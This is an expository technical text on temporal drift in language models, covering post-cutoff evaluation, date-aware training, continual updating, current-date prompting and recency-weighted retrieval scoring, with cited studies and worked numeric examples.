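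Even the small disadvantage over time may have more than one cause. The models learned from responses by several OpenAI models, and later conversations may contain responses from better ones. The matching model would then have learned from better responses as well as more recent prompts.

### What a drop after the cutoff can prove

Researchers often interpret lower scores on test questions from after a model's training cutoff as a sign of contamination, where older questions were in the training data and the model remembered the answers. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed how much this sign depends on the wording of the questions. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months and had a language model, o4-mini, write multi-step questions from them. Eight models with different cutoffs answered 1,643 of these questions, and their scores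 rose by an average of 2.2 points after the cutoffs (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8).

The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of some of the same papers. On these questions, three models' scores fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after their cutoffs. On similar questions from an earlier collection of papers, three other models' scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

Rewriting had a similar effect on programming problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop after their cutoffs on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated problems. When o4-mini reworded 400 of the problems so that the same solutions still worked, the clear drop disappeared. For questions about events listed on Wikipedia, the effect was mixed:

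| Model | Change after cutoff, original wording | Change after cutoff, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.7 points | −0.6 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.0 points | +2.8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.6 points | −5.0 points |

Two causes of the drop could explain most of these results, though not GPT-4's improvement. A model may remember the exact wording of an old question, an advantage that rewording removes. It may also lack facts about recent events, which rewording can't supply. Only remembered wording should matter for programming problems, because they contain everything needed to solve them. Both causes should affect questions about events, which is consistent with the drop that remained for GPT-4o-mini.

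A test may be contaminated even when there is no drop. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of questions written by a language model. The model-written questions mostly hid the connection to papers OLMo 2 had trained on.

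Scores may also drop after the cutoff only because newer questions are harder. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current models on puzzles from an online forum. All nine scored 6 to 24 points lower on puzzles posted from May 2026 onwards than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. But three of the models had stated cutoffs in June 2026, so their training data could include some of the new puzzles, and two of the three largest drops came from those models. With only 56 new puzzles, each drop has a standard error of about 8 points, so most of the drops could be due to chance.

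Comparing models with different cutoffs helps separate these causes. Suppose an older model scores 70% on last year's questions and 58% on this year's, while a newer model whose training data cover both years scores 74% and 70%. The newer model's 4-point drop suggests how much harder the questions became, so the other 8 points of the older model's 12-point drop would come from its earlier cutoff. This assumes that harder questions affect both models equally, which can be far from true. In *Puzzling-Bench*, the scores of the three models with late cutoffs dropped by 6, 16 and 24 points.

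When deciding whether to release a model, the score on new questions is the better guide in every case, because future users will also ask new questions. The cause of a lower score matters when choosing a remedy, since current documents can supply missing facts but won't make a hard puzzle easier.

### A table of training and test periods

A single model's scores across periods reflect both its age and the difficulty of each period. Holzinger and Colletti separate these two effects further with a table they call a temporal drift matrix. For each period, they train a model on all data up to that point and test it on every period. They keep 30% of each period's data out of training so that each model can also be tested on unseen examples from the years it trained on.

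Here is a small invented table, with accuracy in percent:

| Trained up to | Tested on 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 84 | 81 | 78 | 68 |
| 2023 | 84 | 86 | 83 | 72 |
| 2024 | 85 | 87 | 88 | 76 |
| 2025 | 85 | 87 | 88 | 82 |

The diagonal, from 84 to 82, gives each model's score on the last year of its training data. Cells to the right of the diagonal give its scores on later years. Scores rise from 68 to 82 down the 2025 column as the training data become more recent, which shows how much retraining would help.

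To draw a decay curve, average all cells with the same lag between training and testing:

F(lag) = the mean of M(i, i + lag) over all training cutoffs i

where M(i, j) is the score of the model trained up to period i and tested on period j. At a lag of zero the average is (84 + 86 + 88 + 82)/4 = 85. At one year it is (81 + 83 + 76)/3 = 80, at two years (78 + 72)/2 = 75, and at three years 68. The model appears to lose 5 points in each of the first two years and 7 in the third.

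The curve is least reliable at three years, because that value comes from a single cell. This cell combines the smallest training set with the hardest test year, on which even the model trained up to 2025 scores only 82%. Subtracting each cell from the diagonal score in its column, as Thomas and colleagues do with loss, corrects for the difficulty of the test year. The average drops are then 5.3, 10 and 14 points after one, two and three years, so the apparent acceleration in the third year disappears.

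Real data show why the correction matters. One of Holzinger and Colletti's tasks was to classify American school portraits as male or female. Their largest convolutional network, a type that looks for small local patterns in an image, was trained on portraits up to 1944 and then up to 1978:

| Trained up to | Accuracy on that year | Average accuracy on later years |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 97.1% | 80.2% |
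| 1978 | 85.9% | 91.4% |

The model in the second row probably did better on later years because the portraits from 1978 were hard to classify, not because it improved with age. Of the 21 models trained up to 1978, 18 did better on later years.

The table also prevents a mistake in choosing between types of model. As noted earlier, the networks that were most accurate on their own period declined fastest. Yet many of them were still more accurate afterwards:

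| Model for school portraits | Average loss on later years | Average accuracy on later years |
|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 13.7 points | 79.0% |
| Small network with no built-in sense of space | 7.1 points | 62.3% |
| DINOv3, a pretrained image model | 7.9 points | 57.9% |

A team that picked the model with the smallest drop in accuracy would give up almost 17 points of accuracy on later years. The choice depends on how long the model must last, because the accuracy curves converge and then cross at long lags, where all the models approach the 50% expected from guessing. The choice hardly mattered for sorting scientific papers by subject, where every type of network trained for the task lost about 3 points.

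Few teams can afford to train a large language model for every row of the table. They can use their earlier releases instead, but these may also differ in size and training method, so the results would reflect those differences as well as ageing. Small models trained for the purpose, like those of Thomas and colleagues, avoid that problem but may not behave like the large one. At a minimum, a team can test the finished model on each month between its cutoff and its release and report the months separately, because a single average over all dates would hide any trend.

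### Forecasting the next score

A test before release is useful only if it predicts scores after release. Suppose a model scored 84, 82, 80 and 77 on questions from the last four years. The average is 80.75, and a team that publishes only this average is in effect forecasting the same score for next year. Using the latest score as the forecast gives 77. A straight line fitted to the four scores falls by 2.3 points a year and gives 75. If the model must be withdrawn when its score drops below 76, only the straight line predicts a problem next year.

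Thomas and colleagues tested such forecasts on 12 dated datasets. They used 13 open models from four families and counted six of them twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 19. They forecast each score using only earlier scores. The table gives the average error in points and the forecasts for the example.

| Method | Forecast in the example | Error, yearly data | Error, monthly data |
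|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all past scores | 80.75 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score | 77 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Straight line | 75 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 79.25 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2 | – | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Exponential smoothing is an average in which older scores count for less and less. In the example, each new score has a weight of one half. Chronos-2 is a pretrained model for forecasting series of numbers.

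Using the latest score instead of the mean reduced the error by about a third on yearly data and a fifth on monthly data. The gain on yearly data was only about 1 point, because most scores changed slowly. On LiveCodeBench, where scores changed much more, the error fell from 15.5 points to 8.5. The latest score kept a large advantage when the researchers used only months after each model's cutoff, so leaked questions do not explain this gain.

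The straight line did well on monthly data but was only slightly better than the mean on yearly data. Random error is one likely reason. If each score in the example has a random error of 2 points, the mean of four has an error of 1 point, the latest score has 2, and the straight line has about 2.4, because it extends chance differences into the future. A long series of monthly scores gives a more stable line, and smoothing the scores removes noise from individual months. With only four yearly scores, the forecast of 75 is better used as a warning than as the expected result.

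The same methods can help a team choose between models. In a task of sorting papers into categories by their titles, a team choosing by the mean of past scores would have picked Llama 3.1 70B in all 11 years tested, even though Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on was the best model in 10 of them. Qwen had overtaken Llama, but the older scores kept Llama's average higher. Across the yearly datasets, methods that accounted for time roughly halved the number of choices that lost more than 2 points of accuracy.

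However, the method with the smaller forecasting error is not always better for choosing a model. On monthly data, the latest score predicted performance better than the mean but was worse for choosing models. If next month's questions are harder for every model, all the forecasts will be too high by a similar amount, and the ranking will still be right. Only errors that differ between models lead to a bad choice. When Thomas and colleagues removed the error that all models shared, the latest score's advantage over the mean shrank from 20% to 3%. Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23% and was also better than the mean for choosing models. A team that compares models every month should therefore use several months of scores, with more weight on the recent ones.

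## Training models to know when facts were true

A language model can have the right answer in its training data and still give an outdated one. Web pages from different years contradict each other, and developers usually shuffle them together without dates. Suppose a footballer spent several years at club A and then moved to club B, and 60% of the training sentences that name the player's club come from the earlier years. Let x be the text so far, y the words that follow and t the year of the document. A model that never receives t learns an average over the years:

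P(y|x) = the sum over all years t of P(t|x) × P(y|x,t)

It gives club A a probability of 60%, so it names club A whichever year the user means. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) found such errors. When they asked an undated model who headed the British government in 2011, it named Theresa May, who took office in 2016.

Much larger models have the same problem. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained a 6-billion-parameter model on shuffled web pages that Common Crawl collected from 2020 to 2024. They tested it on facts that change, such as who coached a team in a given year. Its accuracy peaked on questions about 2015 and 2020 and was close to chance on questions about 2024. They suggest that the model did better on older facts because it saw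 them more often, since the same pages recur in successive crawls.

### A date on every document

The simplest remedy is to put the year in front of the text, as in "year: 2014", so that the model can learn P(y|x,t) instead of the average over all years. Dhingra and colleagues tried this with T5, a Google model that fills in blanks. They took a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018, removed names and dates from the sentences, and trained the model to restore them.

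They compared three versions: a model given no dates, a model given the year in front of every sentence, and a set of nine separate models, one per year. The main test, TempLAMA, has 50,310 statements to complete, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", each tied to a year. The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Version | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 |
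|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| Nine yearly models | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Year in front | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

Adding the date gave consistent but small gains of 1.5 to 2.4 points over the undated version. It made no useful difference to a model with 110 million parameters, while one with 11 billion gained about 2 points on changing facts. A larger model probably has more room to store several answers to one question. The yearly models did well on short-lived facts but badly on lasting ones, because each had only a ninth of the evidence. The undated version did well on lasting facts but worse than the yearly models on facts that held for less than five years.

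The method adds only a few tokens to each example, but it needs a date for every document. The date only roughly indicates when the facts inside were true, since an article from 2016 may describe a war in the 1990s or an election planned for 2017. It still adds information that most of the text lacks, as fewer than 4% of the news sentences mentioned a year from the training period.

### Separate models for separate periods

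A stricter approach keeps the periods apart altogether. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained six models of 480 million parameters each, the first on web pages from 2013 and 2014 and the last on pages from 2023 and 2024. When a question concerns a particular year, the system switches off the models trained on later periods and mixes the predictions of the rest:

P(next token) = the sum over the remaining models k of w_k × P_k(next token)

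The weights w_k add up to 1. They can be equal, or a small additional network can set them based on the question. To update the system, a developer trains one more model on the newest pages and leaves the others unchanged, which preserves what the old models learned.

Faro and colleagues tested the system on 10,063 multiple-choice questions in which the wrong options include answers from earlier and later years. It scored about 3% higher than several open models with around 3 billion parameters, which received the year only in the question. For recent questions, the system uses six models of 480 million parameters each, or 2.9 billion in total, so it is about the same size as the open models, although the paper presents the result as a win for much smaller models. The paper also reports up to 15% fewer timing errors, but it describes these in one place as answers from the future and in another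 as any answer from the wrong time.

This approach reduced general ability. On eight standard tests unrelated to dates, the best versions of the system averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the pages. Each of the six models in the system had to learn grammar and common knowledge from its own share of the data.

Some developers also need strict cutoffs to test forecasting methods on past data, such as share prices, because they can't trust the results if the language model was trained on text about what happened next. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) introduced a series of models without knowledge of the future for such uses. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a larger series of twelve models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of text.

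Fine-tuning could have reintroduced later knowledge, because present-day people or models write most of the example answers that developers use. Yan and colleagues therefore had a language model write questions and answers from each year's web pages. It could use only words from the source page and a fixed list of connecting words, and a script rejected any pair that broke this rule. This produced about 60,000 pairs for each year.

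They then had the models classify 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. When each year's headlines were rated by the model with the previous year's cutoff, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, including those from years covered by its training data, the figure was 0.330. Later models also score slightly higher on general tests, so knowledge of the outcomes may not explain the whole difference.

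Each round of pretraining took about 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. One model of this size needs roughly that many hours to train on 100 billion tokens, so the whole family probably took about 24,000 hours. Training a new version of a large commercial model from scratch for every year would be far more expensive.

Both projects sorted pages by the date Common Crawl collected them, so a model "of 2015" was trained on no text written after that year. But a page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s, and the training data includes plenty of such older text, so the model still averages over earlier years.

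### Training in chronological order

Developers can also keep one model and change only the order of its training data. Fabre and colleagues trained a second 6-billion-parameter model on web pages from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order, using about 315 billion tokens per year. They saved a finished version after each year's data.

Each version was most accurate on questions about the year just before its cutoff. The last version correctly answered 38.6% of four-option multiple-choice questions about 2024, compared with 32.4% for 2020 and 34.1% for 2018. Guessing would score about 25%, so even its best year was weak. When it had to write its own answers, it did far better on questions about the best-known people and teams than on those about the less popular half.

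The comparison with the shuffled model is slightly uneven, because the chronological model also read pages from 2025, many of which would describe events in 2024. But the version that stopped at 2024 also peaked just before its cutoff, in a period where the shuffled model was already declining, so the extra pages can't explain the whole effect.

Sorting the data needs no extra computation, and by the end of training the two models did equally well on general tests. But the chronological model lagged behind for the first half of training, and it lost older facts as it gained newer ones. Fabre and colleagues tried two ways to recover them. First, they averaged the parameters of the yearly versions, giving most of the weight to the latest. Accuracy for 2025 fell from 38.3% to 29.6%, and it also fell for 2018. Second, they used equal shares of pages from 2020 and 2025 in the final phase of training.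 The model improved slightly on older facts but got worse on those from 2021 onwards. Other proportions only moved the drop in accuracy from one period to another.

Training on data in chronological order may also reduce the training needed to update a model later. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) compared small, 110-million-parameter models trained on chronological and shuffled data. The chronological model needed 53 further training steps to replace a fact with a new one, while the shuffled model needed 89. The chronological model needed 38 steps to add a fact, and the shuffled model needed 57.

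The same paper points out that date prefixes are less useful when a model is trained on documents in chronological order. Nearly all neighbouring documents then share the same year, so the prefix adds little, whereas in shuffled data the year varies between documents and helps the model predict the text. A developer who wants the model to use the prefix therefore has a reason to keep some of the data shuffled.

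### Adding new data without losing the old

Most developers already have a model and want to update it. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated eleven years of updates in *TiC-LM*. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on web pages from May 2013, then updated them with 113 further crawls, in order, up to July 2024. In some runs, each update used only new pages. In others, it also replayed old pages, with half of the tokens coming from the new crawl and the other half split equally among all earlier crawls.

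The baseline for comparison is a series of seven models trained from scratch, one roughly every two years, with the latest available model used at each point. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter models on general web text. Each number is the difference in log-perplexity from a single model trained from scratch on data up to July 2024. Lower is better, and 0.082 means a perplexity about 8.5% higher. The two replay runs also lowered the maximum learning rate from one update to the next.

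| Method | Training tokens | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pages only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half new, half replayed | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal share for every month so far | 440 billion | −0.003 | 0.050 | 0.166 |
| New model every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Updates with only new pages gave the best results on the current month and the worst on earlier ones. The half-and-half mixture almost matched retraining on earlier months and beat it on current and later ones, with 2.6 times less computation. Part of its advantage is that a model retrained every two years is out of date for much of that time. The equal-share mixture did worse on the current month because new pages became an ever smaller part of it, falling to 1% by the hundredth month.

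The saving comes from not starting again from scratch, rather than from learning more per token. The updated models in the table had been trained on up to twice as much text as the retrained model of the same date. When Li and colleagues trained both on the same number of tokens, the updated model performed worse.

Replay also hurt performance in fields that change quickly. On the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, replay worsened the current-month figure from −0.002 to 0.032, since many of the replayed pages were older than the library. On the older library NumPy, it improved the figure from 0.070 to 0.038. It also hurt performance on answers from the programming site Stack Overflow but helped on answers about mathematics.

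These results look more favourable to replay than those of Fabre and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Perplexity on general web text depends on every word, and most old text doesn't contradict new text. The questions about coaches and office-holders cover only facts that have changed. For those facts, replaying an undated page from 2020 teaches the model the old answer again, along with the rest of the page.

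Dates can remove this conflict, because a sentence marked 2019 does not contradict one marked 2015. Dhingra and colleagues further trained their finished models on a mixture of news from 2019 and from 2010 to 2018. The model trained without dates learned the new facts but got worse on the old ones. The model trained with dates lost very little as long as no more than 60% of the mixture was new. With an even mixture, it needed only 10,000 further steps to match a dated model retrained from scratch for 300,000. That test covered a single year of new data, and nobody in these studies has repeated it over a decade of updates. Li and colleagues list timestamps among the things to try next.

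### Choosing training data by age

A developer training a new model must decide how much old text to include. The excess loss between distant years is one reason to leave some of it out, but old pages also contain knowledge that has not changed. Thomas and colleagues tested this choice at three stages of training.

Thomas and colleagues compared pretraining on all web text up to a cutoff with pretraining on only the last five years of it, and measured perplexity on text from the following year. Using only the recent data usually gave lower perplexity on web pages and on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. On arXiv, an online archive mainly of physics, mathematics and computer science papers, neither choice was clearly better. They suggest sampling old data less often as it ages rather than discarding it.

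Testing on recent text is a good way to choose between kinds of data. In 97% of cases, the kind that did better on the latest year's text also did better on the next year's. Five-year-old tests were still reliable for PubMed and arXiv, but for web pages they identified the better option only 51% of the time, about the same as chance.

The second stage was continued pretraining, in which a developer adapts a finished model to one field. The researchers gave each model a small amount of PubMed or arXiv text from a single year. Training on text from the current year always gave better results than training on text five years old. The newest year was always best for PubMed, but for arXiv it was best in only 12 of 18 cases. Picking the arXiv year by its results on current papers, instead of assuming the newest was best, removed 87% of the average loss from wrong choices.

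At the third stage, experts with limited time label examples for fine-tuning. In one test, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was fine-tuned to identify the type of programming weakness behind a reported security flaw. With the same number of labelled examples, it did better on the next year's flaws if all the examples came from the most recent year than if they came from all earlier years. The average gain was 2.63 percentage points, and the recent examples gave better results in all 20 combinations of year and labelling budget. Choosing recent examples adds no work if the experts have not yet started labelling. However, the finding comes from one model and one fast-moving field, and the arXiv results suggest that it may not hold elsewhere.

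Fine-tuning on recent examples can't fully make up for old pretraining data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* compared 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each and found that a time gap between pretraining and test data lowered performance even after fine-tuning.

### Putting today's date in the prompt

Many developers leave training as it is and write the current date into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this changes the year a model treats as current, using two measures.

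The researchers used two methods to find which year a model treats as the present. The first was to ask the model for the current year, using ten differently worded prompts. The second was to compare the verb tenses it predicts for different years. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "will", "is" or "are". The researchers went through the years in order until they found one for which the past tense was less likely than the present or future, and took that year as the present implied by the model's verbs.

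The tense year forms in pretraining, while the stated year settles only in fine-tuning. In 13 models without fine-tuning, the tense year was within 10 months of the training cutoff on average, while an earlier method based on perplexity was off by 2.7 years. The tense year can therefore help outsiders who can read a model's word probabilities estimate a cutoff that its developer has not published. Before fine-tuning, the stated year of the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 varied by about 15 years from one prompt to another. Afterwards it was always 2023, the most common year in the model's fine-tuning data.

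The researchers then gave models each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 as the current year and counted how often each measure matched exactly.

| Model | Stated year matched | Tense year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B, fine-tuned with a dated system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
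| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Fine-tuning with a dated prompt taught the small OLMo model to repeat the year it was given, but the year hardly affected its verb tenses. When told that it was 2041, the model still used tenses that fitted 2024. Size alone does not solve the problem, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model often failed on both measures.

Stronger interventions did not move both years together either. The researchers added a constant to every year in the fine-tuning data, making eight versions of the small OLMo model with target years from 1988 to 2223. The stated year matched the target almost exactly, but the tense year matched only in the 2029 version and stayed near 2020 when the target was 1988 or 2223. The researchers also edited the model's weights directly. One kind of edit changed the stated year but not the tenses. Another brought the tense year within six years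 of all eight targets, but the model still stated 2022 or 2023.

The 1.7% figure makes prompting look worse than it would be in ordinary use, because most deployed models are a year or two past their cutoff rather than a century. The small OLMo model's tense year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so only 12 of the 351 target years could have matched, and about six did. Some of those six may have matched regardless of the prompt, because the model's default year was already in that range.

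A date in the prompt is still useful because it lets a model calculate someone's age or work out that its training data ended two years ago. But a correct answer to "What year is it?" does not show that the model treats the years since its training cutoff as past. It might give the year as 2026 and then describe a conference planned for 2025 as upcoming. This example is inferred from the verb test, since van Adrichem and colleagues did not measure how the mismatch affects longer answers. A developer can check for the problem by asking the model about events that were planned before the cutoff and took place after it.

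Including a date in a prompt can help more if the model was trained on text labeled with dates. In the T5 experiments, text from 2014 began with "year: 2014" throughout training, so the model learned which facts went with that year. A model trained on undated pages has far less opportunity to learn that link.

### What a dated model can signal

Dates can also help a model become less sure of a fact as time passes. Suppose that facts of a certain kind change with probability h each year. The chance that one still holds after n years is then

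(1 − h)^n

If 30% of head coaches leave each year, a model that correctly names a team's coach at its training cutoff has a 49% chance of still being right two years later. If it names the capital of Alaska, the chance stays close to 100%. A model can learn how quickly each kind of fact changes only if its training text spans many years and it can tell which year each document comes from.

Dhingra and colleagues tested for this behaviour by asking about the years from 2019 to 2029. All their models became less confident in the answers that had been right in 2018. In the dated model, confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before than for those that had not. They also wrote 86 questions about the future, such as where the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, would be in 2022. On these, a version of T5 without the extra news training was equally confident about every year and every kind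 of fact. The dated model became less sure about things that change often, and until 2022 it stayed about as sure of things that rarely or never change. After that it began to doubt even permanent facts, so its confidence was a useful signal for about four years beyond its training data. That limit is approximate because it is based on only 86 questions.

This confidence reflects how often such facts usually change, not whether this one has changed. If a coach who had held the post for 20 years resigned the day after the cutoff, the model would remain confident in the old name. Dates could not supply the new name either. None of the models in the study correctly completed a statement whose answer had changed after training. The dated model's lead on facts from 2019 and 2020 came entirely from answers that had not changed.

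A model with a strict cutoff gives even less warning. When Yan and colleagues asked their 2024 model about Claude Code, a programming tool that came out in February 2025, it invented a description. It had no record of the product, and its training hadn't taught it that an unfamiliar name might mean its knowledge was out of date. To answer such questions, a system needs further training or access to newer documents when it responds.

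## Retrieving current documents instead of outdated ones

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can give a model facts newer than its training data, but only if the search finds the right version of a document. Most systems search in two steps. First, an embedding model turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, and the system picks the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. Then a second model, called a re-ranker, often reorders these passages before the language model reads the top few.

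Retrieving passages by similarity does not check whether they are still true. In *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu (2026) gives the example of a company policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the policy is almost equally similar to both versions, because they differ by a single number. So even when retrieval keeps a model from relying on outdated training data, it can still give the model outdated documents.

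Naming a version in the question does little to help an ordinary search find the right page. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked for the default value of a setting in version 2.0 of the programming library PyTorch. The setting did not exist until version 2.1. The search ranked the page for version 2.0 last of seven because, unlike the later pages, it did not describe the setting.

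### How outdated passages harm answers

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage from outdated documents with 96,124 questions about facts that had changed. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and used a small model to pick out the edits that changed a fact. Language models then turned each change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. The researchers also built a search engine covering current and old versions of the articles.

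They tested three language models on 10,000 of the questions. They gave the models the current date and the date of each passage's last edit, and told them to prefer the newest information. In one experiment, each model read seven passages, one of which contained the current answer. The other six were either all distractors (passages on a similar subject that did not answer the question) or five distractors and one outdated passage.

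| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6% | 79.8% | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 70.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.9% | 54.3% | 4.6% | 20.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model answered "I don't know." A single outdated passage more than tripled the rate of wrong answers, even though the right answer was always among the passages. The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search found only outdated passages, and were more likely to answer "I don't know" when it found neither outdated nor current ones.

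The order of the passages also mattered, and the better order differed between models. The study scores a model by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of correct ones. Llama 3.1 70B scored 75 with the newest passage first and 51 with it last, while Qwen 2.5 7B went from −3 to 44. A team that switches to another language model therefore needs to test the order again.

Ranking older documents lower kept many outdated documents out of the search results but also some current ones, probably because a page can be correct without a recent edit. Without this age penalty, the search engine's top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. With the penalty, these figures fell to 70% and 50%.

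These three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The outdated passages also came from earlier versions of the same articles, so they resembled the current ones more closely than outdated web pages usually would.

Language models have even less information for identifying the current document when they do not receive the dates. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, wrote questions about invented companies and mixed each correct document with outdated, false and irrelevant ones. The outdated documents read as if they were current, and the researchers withheld each document's date. Three models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered at most 21% of the questions correctly when given five documents and at most 13% when given ten. The false documents account for some of these errors, so the test does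 not isolate the effect of age.

### Freshness signals

A freshness signal is information about a document's age, version or validity. Five are in common use, and each can mislead.

| Signal | What it shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | When the text first appeared | Editors keep an old page up to date, or a new article repeats old facts |
| Last edit | When someone last changed the page | A corrected comma or an automatic re-dating makes an unrevised page look new |
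| Version number | Which edition the text belongs to | Publishers maintain several versions at once, so a higher number may not mean a later date |
| Validity interval | The period in which a rule or fact holds | Authors often don't know the end date when they write, and nobody adds it later |
| Supersession link | Which document replaces this one | The replacement comes from another publisher or changes only one paragraph |

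Comparing successive copies of a page can reveal when it has a new date but no new content. Ouyang and colleagues used a small model to find changed facts, and it was right 96.8% of the time. A similar model could give each page a "last factual change" date that ignores cosmetic edits. That date wouldn't show whether an editor had since checked the page and found nothing to change, but a separate "last reviewed" date would.

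Sorting documents by version number and sorting them by date can produce different orders. Stuhlmann and colleagues point out that Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and that the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10. A system that sorts by date would treat the older 3.6 line as more current than 3.8.

Validity intervals are especially useful for laws and contracts. When a legislature amends a rule, the old rule remains correct for the period it covered, as *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) notes. Someone correcting a 2023 tax return needs the 2023 rules, but a search that always ranks the newest document first would return the wrong ones.

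Some systems store search results and reuse them to save time and money, so a user may get last week's version of a page that its publisher updated this morning. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that a stored result is out of date before reusing it. The estimate depends on the question and on how quickly information in that field changes.

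### A simple recency score

The simplest way to use a date is to give newer pages a bonus:

score = similarity + w × 2^(−age/half-life)

The weight w is the largest possible bonus, and the half-life is the time in which the bonus halves. With w = 0.1 and a half-life of 180 days, a two-year-old page with a similarity of 0.82 gets a bonus of 0.006 and scores 0.826. A ten-day-old page with a similarity of 0.78 gets a bonus of 0.096 and scores 0.876, so it ranks first. Any w above about 0.044 would move the newer page ahead.

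The same rule can rank the worse page first when the fact never changes. Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol. A ten-year-old page from a chemistry handbook gives the answer and has a similarity of 0.86. Its bonus is almost zero, so it scores 0.860. A ten-day-old news article about ethanol fuel doesn't mention the boiling point and has a similarity of 0.79, but its bonus raises its score to 0.886, so it ranks first.

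A false date causes a similar problem. If a website puts yesterday's date on the two-year-old page from the first example, the page's score rises from 0.826 to 0.920, and it ranks above the page that really is new.

Some systems multiply instead of adding:

score = similarity × 2^(−age/half-life)

*Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) compares the two forms and describes the additive one as a soft preference for recent documents. Multiplication lowers the scores of old pages much more. With a half-life of 180 days, the two-year-old page scores only 0.049, so a ten-day-old page with a similarity of 0.1 would beat it. The half-life therefore has to be chosen more carefully in this form. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, uses 30 days, while the database Qdrant lets its users choose.

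In *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, Grofsky (2025) tested an additive score on 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities. Each of five queries asked for the latest vulnerabilities of one type, such as buffer overflows. Grofsky's formula weights similarity by α and recency by 1 − α. Dividing it by α gives the score above, with w = (1 − α)/α. The half-life was 14 days.

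| Ranking method | Queries with the newest relevant record in the top 10 | Share of the top 10 that was relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0 of 5 | 84% |
| 50 most similar records, sorted by date | 1 of 5 | 80% |
| Recency score, w = 0.43 | 2 of 5 | 76% |
| Recency score, w = 2.33 | 3 of 5 | 68% |

A larger recency bonus retrieved more of the newest records but also more irrelevant ones. Sorting the 50 most similar records by date helped little, because the newest relevant record was among those 50 for only one query. A system that applies its recency bonus only when re-ranking can miss new documents for the same reason.

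The best settings also differed between collections. On a set of 849,579 log-on records, the score never found the newest record with w = 0.43 and a half-life of 14 days, but found it for both queries with w = 2.33 and a half-life of three days. Grofsky chose and tested these settings on the same few queries, so they would probably do less well on new ones.

### A half-life for each kind of fact

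A single half-life cannot suit both boiling points and share prices. If a fact of a certain kind changes with probability h each year, the natural choice is

half-life in years = ln 2 / −ln(1 − h)

The term 2^(−age/half-life) then equals the chance that the fact still holds. For the head coaches in the earlier example, 30% of whom leave each year, the half-life is about 1.9 years. For a fact that never changes, the half-life is infinite and every page gets the full bonus. The pages are then ranked by similarity alone, which puts the chemistry handbook above the news article.

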